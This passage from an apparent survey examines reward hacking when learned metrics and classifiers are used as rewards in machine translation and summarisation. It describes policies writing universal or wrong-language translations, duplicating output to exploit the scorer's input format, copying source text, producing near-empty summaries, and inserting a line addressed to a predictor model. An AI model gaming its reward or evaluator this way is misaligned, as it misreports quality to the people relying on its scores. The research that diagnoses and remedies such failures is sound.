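| "123" | 0.869 |
| "May the sunshine always be with you." | 0.834 |

Once a policy produces a text that the learned metric scores highly for every source sentence, it can get a high reward without using the source. Each update then makes that text more probable.

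BARTScore had universal translations too. This metric rates a translation by the probability that the language model BART assigns to one text given another. A German–English model trained on it often wrote "Mallorca!" repeatedly. Using a variant that measures the probability of the reference given the output, Yan and colleagues found universal suffixes, strings that can follow a correct translation without lowering its score.

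The other metrics tested did not break down in this way. The changes below are for English–German, measured from the end of supervised training to the point where the reward metric peaked. A fall of more than 100% means a score went from positive to negative. UniTE is another learned metric, used here in the version that takes only the output and the reference as input.

| Metric used as reward | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
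|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| UniTE | +19.1% | −31.7% | +2.7% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

The rise in reward alone does not distinguish the BLEURT run from the COMET run. The fall in BLEU under COMET and UniTE is harder to interpret, because it could reflect valid rewording or a mild loss of accuracy. Yan and colleagues considered these two metrics more robust but added that all the metrics might share faults that comparing them would not reveal.

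The direction of translation also mattered. Training on BLEURT damaged models that translated out of English, but in all three directions into English, COMET and UniTE scores rose along with BLEURT. This may be why Shu and colleagues, who translated only into English, saw no collapse. Pang and colleagues also translated into English, and the fault they found appeared only in long texts.

Yan and colleagues traced the hotel review to the translation model's training data. The English–German corpus contains many near-identical hotel reviews, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so the model could already produce this kind of text easily, which explains how the policy came to produce it. It is less clear why BLEURT rates it so highly. Yan and colleagues suggested that BLEURT's training data share the same bias, but did not test the idea.

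They tried two remedies on the English–German model. The first mixed the reward with the maximum-likelihood loss, as Google had done with BLEU. When the likelihood loss had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable and the learned metrics rose. The second trained the model on two metrics at once, either BLEURT with BERTScore or BLEURT with COMET, so that a text had to score well on both.

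To check whether the universal translations had gone, they calculated the entropy of the outputs on the test set, which is low when a model often writes the same sentence:

$$H = -\sum_{s} f_s \log_2 f_s$$

Here $f_s$ is the share of the outputs that consist of sentence $s$. Training on BLEURT alone gave an entropy of 6.58, the same as if the model had used 96 sentences equally often. Training on either pair of metrics gave 11.55, the same as for the human translations. This is the maximum for 3003 outputs ($\log_2 3003 = 11.55$), so virtually every output was different.

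The remedies therefore stopped the collapse. It is less certain that they also produced better translations than supervised training, because the evidence consists of other automatic scores. With BLEURT and COMET as the joint reward, COMET and UniTE scores both rose by about 14.5%. But COMET was part of the reward, and UniTE is built on the same pre-trained language model as COMET.

### Checking one metric with another

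Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, measured how misleading a related metric can be. In this test, which did not use reinforcement learning, a translation model wrote 20 Chinese candidates for each English sentence, and a program used COMET to choose one. COMET's average rose, as expected, from 87.22 to 88.38. The average for CometKiwi, a related metric that works without a reference, also rose, from 81.23 to 81.95, while BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21.

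Part of the gain in COMET was spurious. COMET rose by almost 2 points on average even where a score based on matching characters stayed the same. When ordinary systems differ by that much, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time. Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings. Choosing translations by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less. A second learned metric is therefore a weak check on the first, because the two tend to have similar training data and designs.

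*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warns that its automatic rankings may favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own outputs. The WMT organisers planned to base the official ranking on human evaluation.

The problem persists in larger translation models. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to translate colloquial video subtitles. Their reward model, which had learned to tell GPT-4o's translations from the untrained model's, was 99.5% accurate. During GRPO training the reward kept rising, but the policy began to add content that was not in the source, and it ended up worse than a model trained by ordinary supervision on the same texts. The high accuracy was misleading because it applied to the untrained model's translations, and the policy's translations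 soon stopped resembling those. Li and colleagues got better results by repeatedly retraining the reward model on the policy's latest translations and teaching it to predict BLEU as well.

Researchers have also brought BLEU back into the reward, alongside COMET. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, found that training on a COMET-type metric alone raised that metric while BLEU fell rapidly, as the policy produced vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. When they rewarded the sum of BLEU and COMET, both scores rose. This shows that the two goals are compatible, but it is not independent evidence of better translations, because scores are expected to rise when they are part of the reward.

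### Metrics and reward models compared

Researchers who build translation metrics face the same difficulty as those who build reward models for chat assistants, but the two groups seldom read each other's work. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, counted citations in papers from 2021 to 2025 and found that fewer than 10% went from one field to the other. The main difference between the two scorers is that a metric usually serves one task, while a reward model has to cover many.

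To show the drawbacks of the separation, Gehrmann used a benchmark for reward models that includes pairs of translations. For each pair, the model has to pick the translation that human evaluators rated higher, so random guessing would score 50%. The benchmark's creators had found the harder pairs difficult for general language models and called for more sophisticated methods, but had not tried a translation metric. Gehrmann tested one, the 2022 version of CometKiwi, which has 550 million parameters, and compared it with the two best general models on the benchmark.

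| Judge | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

The old metric worked best for translations into Chinese and nearly best for German, but clearly worst for English. Specialised metrics were also competitive in summarisation. Scores for whether an article supports a summary had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements when they came from a model trained for that purpose, and at most 0.50 when they came from general models, including GPT-5.

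These tests measure how well a network judges texts that already exist. BLEURT also did well on such tests, and the hotel review could not have been predicted from its results. According to Gehrmann, benchmarks for reward models also fail to check whether the size of the difference between two scores makes sense. They check only whether the better text gets the higher score. The size matters in REINFORCE because the size of the reward determines the size of the update.

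Gehrmann recommends that the two fields share methods and test new scorers on each other's benchmarks, but keep the scorers separate. The reason is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

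## Translation models trained without reference translations

Quality estimation needs no reference translations, so it is most useful as a reward for languages with little translated text, much of which comes from automatic web crawls and may be poor. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a model up to 3 million extra sentence pairs in English, Ukrainian and Czech, but its scores did not consistently improve. It improved much more when they used quality estimation as the reward, with only about 10,000 untranslated sentences.

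The drawback is that the scorer has less information. A reference is in the requested language and has a reasonable length, so comparing an output with it gives some indication of whether the output does too. A quality estimation network usually receives only the source $x$ and the output $y$. If a user asks for Polish and the model writes good Slovak, the scorer receives the same input as if the user had asked for Slovak. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, note that developers could train these scorers to take the target language into account, but typically do not.

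Automatic scorers also tend to be least reliable for the languages where they are most needed. For most language pairs, the WMT organisers combined several learned metrics and language-model judges into an automatic ranking. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, they used only chrF++, which counts the characters and words that an output shares with a reference, because nobody had established that the other scores worked for these languages.

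Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested whether scorers could identify catastrophic translations, defined as those a human annotator had rated below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a scorer catches most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. For English–Bhojpuri, where some systems had written a mixture of languages, a second human annotator scored 78% and the quality estimation metric CometKiwi scored 58%.

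### Rewards that rose as quality fell

He and colleagues began with LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a translation model covering 200 languages. After ordinary supervised training, each model wrote eight translations of every source sentence in a batch. A quality estimation network chose the best of the eight, and supervised training then made that translation more probable. They repeated this for 10 or 20 rounds. The method is simpler than REINFORCE, but like REINFORCE, it moves the model towards whatever the network rates highly.

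Sometimes that was a bad translation. For a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky, the scorer COMET-QE-DA gave these rewards when the target language was English:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:" | 2.84 |
| The same heading followed by five invented rules, including never to drink alone | 5.60 |
| A German translation of the heading | 4.58 |

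Choosing the best of eight samples can spread such errors quickly. Suppose that 5% of a model's outputs are in the wrong language and that the scorer always rates them highest. The chance that at least one of eight samples is in the wrong language is $1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$, so about a third of the examples for the next round would contain the error. If the model then made the error a third of the time, the share in the following round would be about 96%. He and colleagues similarly found that wrong languages and abnormal lengths were uncommon for much of training and then surged, although the real scorer did not always favour the error.

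They ran this experiment with both models, once on English paired with Chinese and German, and once on Ukrainian paired with English and Czech, for which they had less translated text. In three of the four runs with COMET-QE-DA, the BLEURT score on development data fell at some point while the reward kept rising. BLEURT also has serious faults as a reward, but they did not use it in training here.

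The remedy was a rule that excluded the two commonest kinds of error:

$$r^{+}(x,y) = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } |y|/|x| \notin [L,U] \text{ or } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ r(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A language-identification program checked the language. The limits $L$ and $U$ enclosed the most common half of the length ratios in the translated training data, so the rule must also have excluded many good translations. This does little harm when there are eight candidates to choose from. The table gives average BLEURT scores on the test data.

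| Model and languages | Supervised model | Quality estimation only | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, Chinese and German | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-2, Ukrainian and Czech | 58.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| NLLB, Chinese and German | 61.2 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| NLLB, Ukrainian and Czech | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

The table understates how often quality fell during training, because He and colleagues tested the version of each model that had done best on the development data. Only the last row shows a collapse, and only in some directions. English–Ukrainian improved slightly without the rule, while Ukrainian–English fell from 62.7 to 33.2. The Ukrainian–English chrF score, which is based on shared character sequences, fell from 45.3 to 10.2, as one would expect if most of the output was not in English.

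The rule did not always work. With another scorer, UniTE-MUP, NLLB's average for Chinese and German was 61.2 before training, 61.0 after training without the rule and 60.5 with it. He and colleagues suspected that errors the rule did not cover were the cause. The rule cannot catch a fluent false statement of normal length, and language identification is unreliable for very rare languages. He and colleagues also tried minimum risk training, but the reward again rose as quality fell, and adding a penalty did not make the method stable.

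Professional translators compared LLaMA-2's translations between English and Chinese before and after training with the rule. They judged the new version better or equally good for 92.5% of translations into Chinese and 87.3% of those into English. These figures include ties, but they show that training seldom made a translation worse. The translators did not rate the Ukrainian and Czech output, where the rule had made the greatest difference.

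### Wrong languages, additions and copies

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to many more languages. They collected news sentences in 22 languages and trained models to translate them in 1,016 directions, with 250 sentences per direction. They scored the translations with MetricX, which had performed best in a 2024 comparison of translation metrics. Training used GRPO with eight outputs per sentence and a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$).

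One of their examples is an English sentence about USA Gymnastics and the US Olympic Committee wanting to make sport as safe as possible. The model should have translated it into Chinese. The scores below come from MetricX and xCOMET, both learned metrics that work without a reference.

| Output | MetricX (−25 to 0) | xCOMET (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A Korean translation | −2.36 | 97.90 |
| An English paraphrase of the source | −3.08 | 99.19 |
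| A Chinese translation with an added clause | −2.05 | 81.06 |
| A Chinese translation written twice | −2.91 | 89.97 |

The paper gives the English paraphrase an xCOMET score of −99.19. The minus sign must be a misprint, because xCOMET scores do not go below zero. The paraphrase, though untranslated, therefore got the highest score of the four.

MetricX imitates a human rating scheme that, according to Lavie and colleagues, generally deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one. The Korean output's score of −2.36 is therefore about what a Chinese translation with two or three minor errors would receive. In another English–Chinese example, about the founder of the doorbell company Ring, an English paraphrase scored −0.66, which is less than the deduction for one minor error. In the gymnastics example, the output with the best MetricX score in the table added a claim, absent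 from the source, that athletes can concentrate on training without worrying about safety.

A model can exploit the scorer's input format by writing its translation twice. MetricX and xCOMET work with or without a reference, and they read all the texts joined together. The scorer then receives the source, the translation and what looks like a matching reference. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, learned to do this in 100% of its outputs, but the larger models did not. This is reward hacking, not tampering, because the model changed only its text and the scorer worked as built.

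Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX3-8B, a language model built for more than 100 languages, with MetricX as the only reward. The share of its outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. In some translation directions the model began repeating the source sentence, and MetricX gave these copies a perfect score. A copy preserves the whole meaning of the source, so there is no obvious reason for a network that measures similarity of meaning across languages to score it lower.

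Not every scorer gives high scores to copied source text. Kocmi and colleagues gave a large version of CometKiwi either the reference or a copy of the source as the translation. The references averaged 0.55 and the copies 0.23. When they replaced the first quarter of the reference with source text, the average was 0.46, and it fell further as they copied more. A developer can run this test before training, but it covers only the faults the developer thinks of.

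### Adding checks to the reward

Li and colleagues had dealt with a failing reward model by retraining it as the policy changed. Liu and colleagues left the scorer as it was and added two fixed checks. They call the resulting method WALAR. Its reward is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ \mathrm{MetricX}(x,y) + 20\,F_1(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

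The value −25 is the worst possible MetricX score. $F_1$ measures how well the words of the two texts match. A multilingual network turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, and a source word and an output word count as aligned if their lists are similar enough. With $A$ aligned pairs, $m$ source words and $n$ output words, precision is $P = A/n$, recall is $R = A/m$, and

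$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2A}{m+n}$$

Additions increase $n$ without increasing $A$, while omissions reduce $A$, so both lower the score. Copied source words would align perfectly with themselves, so a model could raise its score by leaving some words untranslated. To prevent this, a program masks stretches of the output that are in another language before the words are aligned.

The gymnastics sentence can illustrate the calculation. The MetricX scores of the over-long and Korean outputs below are real, but the word counts and the score of a faithful translation are invented. The source has 30 words.

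| Output | MetricX | Output words | Aligned pairs | $F_1$ | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful Chinese | −2.50 | 30 | 27 | 0.90 | 15.50 |
| Over-long Chinese | −2.05 | 42 | 27 | 0.75 | 12.95 |
| Korean | −2.36 | – | – | – | −25.00 |

GRPO compares each output's reward with the average for its group. With MetricX alone as the reward, the average for these three outputs is −2.30, so training would make the faithful translation less probable and the over-long one more probable. With the full reward, the average is 1.15, and the faithful translation's probability would rise most. The over-long translation would also become more probable, because the Korean output lowers the average. It would become less probable only in groups with few outputs in the wrong language.

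If all eight outputs are in the wrong language, they all score −25 and the model learns nothing from them. This may be partly why it helped to choose translation directions in which the model already had some ability. Liu and colleagues kept those with a starting score between 1 and 20 on spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words. This selection required reference translations, although the training did not. Without the selection, the results were only slightly worse.

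They tested each part of the reward by training LLaMAX3 with and without it. The next table shows average spBLEU and xCOMET for translation out of seven languages, both measured against references. An output in the wrong language counts as zero for xCOMET. The references averaged 62.0 tokens.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
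| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| Full reward | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The language check solved its intended problem, but spBLEU was still lower than before training. Pang and colleagues had expected something similar when they compared banning individual phrases to a game of whack-a-mole. Liu and colleagues blamed the low spBLEU on over-translation, and adding word alignment brought the average length close to that of the references. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the model trained with only the language check wrote slightly less than the starting model and still had a lower spBLEU.

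Word alignment also moved the two quality scores in opposite directions, raising spBLEU by 5.73 points and lowering xCOMET by 0.59. The large spBLEU gain is probably the better guide, because xCOMET gives high scores to some of the additions that word alignment is meant to prevent. But word alignment could also favour literal translation, since a good idiomatic translation may have few words that match the source one to one. SpBLEU would not reliably reveal such a bias, and no human evaluation compared the versions with and without word alignment.

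### Results in 1,414 directions

Liu and colleagues trained three models with the full reward and tested them on translation into and out of English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili, a total of 1,414 directions across the languages in the test set.

| Model | spBLEU before | spBLEU after | xCOMET before | xCOMET after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.75 | 14.25 | 54.06 | 57.90 |
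| TranslateGemma-4B | 16.01 | 16.97 | 63.16 | 66.14 |
| LLaMAX3-8B | 17.27 | 19.49 | 64.97 | 71.34 |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was not part of the reward, also rated LLaMAX3's translations against the references. Its average rating rose from 57.25 to 67.03 on a scale where 66 means a good translation with minor issues. Part of the improvement was that more outputs were in the right language. For translation into Swahili, the share of outputs in Swahili rose from 83% to nearly 100%.

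Much of the gain in spBLEU did not require reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, the starting LLaMAX3 wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and ordinary supervised learning then trained it on the one with the highest full reward. This raised spBLEU to 18.82, achieving about 70% of GRPO's gain, but raised xCOMET only to 67.27. NLLB-200-1.3B, the older, much smaller specialised translation model that He and colleagues had used, scored 24.32 on spBLEU in the same test, well above all three retrained general language models. Its xCOMET score of 71.24 was about the same as the best of theirs.

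For two translation directions, native speakers compared LLaMAX3's translations from before and after training. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the new translation in 42% of cases and the old one in 24%, and rated the two equal in 34%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51%, 10% and 39%. This is good evidence of a real improvement in those two directions. Only English–Kannada is among the 1,414 test directions, and the only evidence for the other 1,413 is automatic scores.

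### Why the training metric is a poor judge

Pombal and colleagues call the general problem metric interference. An automatic evaluation normally computes $M(x, h(x), r)$, where $h(x)$ is the model's output, $r$ is the reference and $M$ is the metric. Interference occurs when a metric $M'$ has influenced the output, so that the evaluation becomes

$$M(x, h(x; M'), r)$$

and $M'$ is either the same as $M$ or shares its faults. The influence is direct if the metric chooses among finished outputs, and indirect if it affects the model's training. Reinforcement learning is an indirect case. Pombal and colleagues expected indirect interference to be milder, and they tested one form of it by using metrics to select training data. They trained a small model on 80,000 translations chosen from 10 million, either at random or by one of three quality estimation metrics. Each metric gave its best score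 to the model trained on its own selection. BLEU was also higher for all three than for the random selection, so choosing data in this way did help. But the metrics that had made the selections could not settle which selection was best.

Reinforcement learning did more damage to NLLB, which collapsed on Ukrainian and Czech. Its average BLEURT score fell by 18 points, while its COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6. The reward was COMET-QE-DA, which is closely related to COMET. When He and colleagues inspected the output, they found severe wrong-language errors.

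The choice of word-alignment weight in the WALAR reward is a subtler example. Liu and colleagues tried six weights. MetricX was highest with a weight of 0, which removes the word-alignment check, and spBLEU was highest with a weight of 20 (19.71, compared with 12.88 for a weight of 0). Choosing the weight by MetricX would have removed the part of the reward that was there to correct MetricX, so Liu and colleagues chose by spBLEU.

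Interference can also make a metric look worse than it is. Lavie and colleagues found that COMET's average agreement with human rankings of the WMT 2025 systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770 when they left out systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics. Agreement for chrF, which few developers now use as a reward, barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.786. They advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

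Pombal and colleagues propose a correction for cases where human ratings are too expensive. Their method, MintAdjust, uses translations from unaffected models to learn how the interfering metric usually relates to a set of other metrics. It then predicts the scores the affected translations would have received from the interfering metric if that relationship had held. On WMT 2024 data, the corrected scores ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. The method depends on the other metrics being sound, so it cannot correct a fault they all share.

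At WMT 2025, Kocmi and colleagues warned in their preliminary ranking that automatic scores might favour some systems, and the human evaluation confirmed this. One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, had been trained with GRPO, using xCOMET and a language-model judge as rewards. Three of the five scores in the usual automatic ranking came from methods closely related to those rewards. The system came first in that ranking for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. In the human evaluation by Kocmi and colleagues, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest system overall, placing in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs.

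Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system for many languages. Human raters gave it 88.2 out of 100 for English–Chinese, just behind the winner's 88.4. For Icelandic it scored 63.2, compared with 77.6 for Gemini. Nobody tested a version trained without its reward, so the ratings do not prove that the reward caused the difference. Among the language pairs where the system ranked first in the automatic evaluation, the largest gap was in English–Egyptian Arabic, where human raters gave it 3.2 and GPT-4.1 77.0. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, which probably explains the low score. The automatic ranking did not reflect this problem, even though it used references and the language-model judges' instructions named the target language.

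## Summaries rewarded for faithfulness

A summary is faithful if the source text supports everything it states. Supervised summarisers often produce unfaithful summaries, which ROUGE detects poorly, so researchers have used faithfulness itself as a reward. The usual scorer is an entailment classifier, which estimates whether anyone who accepts the source should also accept the summary. Pasunuru and Bansal had compared outputs with human-written summaries, but comparing them with the source requires no such reference.

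### Why empty and copied summaries pass

Faithfulness limits what a summary may state but does not require it to state anything. If $C(y)$ is the set of claims in summary $y$, then $y$ is faithful to source $x$ when

$$x \text{ entails } c \quad \text{for every } c \in C(y)$$

Deleting a claim from a summary can never violate this condition, and a summary with no claims meets it automatically. A summary copied from the source also meets it, because any text entails itself.

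Shorter summaries are also more likely to be entirely faithful. If each claim has an independent 10% chance of being unsupported, a summary with five claims is entirely faithful with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, and a summary with one claim with probability 0.90. A policy can therefore raise its reward by writing less, even if it gets no better at avoiding unsupported claims.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, found that an entailment-based metric could favour copying when used on summaries of several documents. It sometimes scored human-written summaries below those of an untrained model, because some of the model's summaries closely followed the first paragraph of a source.

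### Two-token summaries

Pang, Lelkes and colleagues (2021), in *AgreeSum*, had models read up to four news articles about an event and summarise what all of them report. They collected 7,750 pairs of an article and a human-written summary, and asked annotators whether the article contained all the information in the summary. A classifier trained on the annotators' answers then supplied the reward, which was +1 for each article that entailed the model's summary and −1 for each that did not.

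They also continued supervised training and added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the model's summaries from human-written ones. Human raters found that the article supported the summary in 66.0% of pairs, compared with 54.0% for the best supervised model. Using the opening sentence of one of the articles as the summary did almost as well, at 65.1%. When Pang, Lelkes and colleagues removed the discriminator, the summaries became too poor to include in the results.

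In their 2022 work on reward gaming, Pang and colleagues returned to this task with a new classifier, which agreed with the annotators 79% of the time on development data. They used it as the reward, together with a KL penalty. After training, more than 90% of the summaries were at most two tokens long.

The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, so the data did not determine how the classifier should score shorter ones. BLEURT's high scores for looping translations had a similar cause. But a loop is clearly a bad translation, whereas the classifier was arguably right about the near-empty summaries. A fragment such as "The police" asserts nothing, so the article technically contains all the information in it. A classifier that always answered the annotators' question correctly could have given these summaries the same reward.

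The task also required summaries to be informative, but the annotators did not have to judge this and saw only human-written summaries. Adding near-empty summaries to the training data would therefore help only if annotators answered a different question about them. The experiment does not show how common such a collapse is, because Pang and colleagues wanted to illustrate reward hacking and chose the settings that gave the highest reward.

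### Entailment with a stronger tie to the starting model

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) got much better results from an entailment reward in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They used XSum, a dataset of BBC news articles in which each article's opening sentence serves as the summary and the model sees only the rest. The opening sentence often contains facts that the rest does not repeat, so supervised training teaches models to add unsupported details.

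The reward for a whole summary was

$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha) \log P(\text{entailed} \mid x, y) - \alpha \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

where the last term is the KL penalty. Suppose that a change to a summary raises the classifier's probability of entailment from 0.5 to 0.9, but that the new version is 100 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the change gains 0.53 and costs 0.46, so it pays. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it gains 0.47 and costs 0.92. The logarithm also limits the incentive to keep deleting details, because raising the probability from 0.9 to 1 adds at most 0.1.

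Roit and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model with each value of $\alpha$, using more varied sampling with the lower value. They also trained a supervised model only on examples the classifier had accepted. Three people rated each of 100 summaries per model as faithful or not, salient (containing the important information) or not, and concise or not.

| Training | Entailed (classifier) | ROUGE-1 | Tokens | Faithful (raters) | Salient | Concise |
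|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 45.3 | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Supervised, filtered data | 74.5% | 43.8 | 20.7 | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha=0.2$ | 83.2% | 44.8 | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha=0.1$ | 94.7% | 41.8 | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

With the weaker penalty, the summaries were 18% shorter than the supervised model's and had the lowest ROUGE-1 score, but raters preferred them on all three measures. ROUGE was misleading here because the references were unreliable. Raters judged only 23.6% of them faithful. The model also did not copy long passages. A measure close to the average length of a copied stretch rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 words.

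Part of the improvement came from summaries that said less. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training with the stronger penalty. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced a specific statement with a broader one. For example, in a summary about a child's death at a water park, the model stopped mentioning that the arrests were on suspicion of manslaughter. It also changed the boy's age from three to four, so at least one of those ages was wrong.

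The classifier accepted 94.7% of the best model's summaries, while the raters found only 56.6% faithful. Most of the remaining errors were added names, numbers, places and job titles. One summary correctly called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article did not give his job. Most such additions passed the classifier, so training the model on the classifier's score could not remove them. The classifier may have accepted them because it relied on information from its own training as well as the article.

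The protection also depended on model size. With the same settings, a model with 220 million parameters learned to write summaries half as long as the references, while models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters barely changed the length of their summaries. Roit and colleagues suggested that larger policies can satisfy several aims at once, and that a larger starting model assigns lower probability to uninformative summaries, which makes the KL penalty more effective.

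### Copying in longer texts

Copying becomes a greater danger when the output has many sentences. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied answers that language models write from retrieved passages, a task close to summarising several documents. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the passages supported. In one human-labelled dataset, 12.2% of the sentences that models had written themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. If $s_a$ and $s_c$ are the proportions of original and copied sentences that the passages support, and $\rho$ is the share of sentences that are copied, then

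$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Because $s_c$ is larger than $s_a$, copying more raises the reward without making the model's own sentences more reliable. The table shows the results when Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward. An "empty" sentence is one that the classifier accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

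| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct answer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Each penalty reduced copying but led to more refusals and empty sentences. Pham and colleagues had more success when they scored each sentence separately and gave credit only if it was original, added information beyond the question and was supported by the passages. Across four models and five datasets, this cut the error rate of original sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported original sentences by a median of 46%. Their test for copying detects only matching strings of words, so a close paraphrase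 still counts as original. The next section covers how copying can also develop under a reward learned from human preferences.

### Summaries rewarded for their usefulness in prediction

A reward can also measure whether a summary contains the information needed for some task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this approach at LinkedIn in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy condensed a member's profile, professional record, job searches and past applications into a short description. A larger language model then read the description and a job advert, and predicted whether the member had applied.

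One version of the reward was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. Another used the predictor's confidence:

$$R = (2a-1)\left(\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})\right)$$

where $a$ is 1 if the member applied and 0 if not. For a member who did apply, a predicted probability of 0.8 earns 1.4 and a probability of 0.99 earns 4.6. The simpler reward is 1 in both cases. The confidence-based reward therefore keeps favouring evidence that makes the predictor more certain, even when the prediction is already correct.

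The policy came to write mostly about members' recent job-seeking activity and used little from the other sources, since less decisive details hardly affected the predictor's confidence. One description of a system administrator repeated several times that the person applied for such jobs. It ended by saying that the "relevance score for these job types is extremely high", which is more an instruction to the predictor than a fact about the person.

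A language model, whose judgments were checked by people, scored these descriptions at 84.7% for accuracy and 75% for conciseness. Descriptions produced with the simpler reward scored 89.5% and 94%. Coverage was almost the same, at 80.1% and 80.7%. However, coverage measured how many sources a description reflected, so a brief mention could count as much as a full account. The evidence that the model neglected some sources therefore comes mainly from reading the descriptions.

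Without a limit on length, the policy also wrote longer and longer descriptions. Arora and colleagues added a penalty that grew with the square of the number of tokens above 150, and the length settled near 150 tokens. They also penalised extra paragraphs, because the policy sometimes used them to list jobs the member might like.

Invented details can also make a summary more useful for prediction. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to keep a running summary of a conversation or scientific paper. They rewarded it partly for making the user's goals or the answers to later questions easier to predict. To discourage invention, they added a reward for text that was more probable given the source than without it.

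In conversations, the added reward reduced the share of fabricated or distorted claims from 6.48% to 4.27% and nearly doubled the number of supported ones. With scientific papers, that share was already very low and rose from 0.56% to 1.06%. The score on questions answered from the summary alone still rose from 51.5% to 66.4%. The added reward seems to have reduced fabricated or distorted claims mainly where the model had to infer what a user wanted.

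### Adding a reward for coverage

A reward for covering the source removes the advantage of near-empty summaries. Li, Xu and colleagues had a language model list the main topics of each source document and its summary. Coverage measures how closely the source's topics match those in the summary, and precision measures the reverse. The reward combines the two into an $F_1$ score, which is high only if both are high. Early summaries ran to as much as five times the intended length, so the researchers added a reward for staying near a target length. They read 200 summaries and found none that simply repeated topic words. However, a summary can match the source's topics and still be false. As with ROUGE-1, reversing who killed whom need not change the score, so a coverage reward of this kind still needs a separate test of faithfulness.

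Other recent rewards make similar compromises. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) gives keyword coverage half of the total weight, because leaving out key information was the most common failure in early experiments. *SUMONE* (2026) rewards summaries from which a model can reconstruct hidden parts of the original, and penalises length. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the reward during training to balance consistency, coherence, relevance and fluency.

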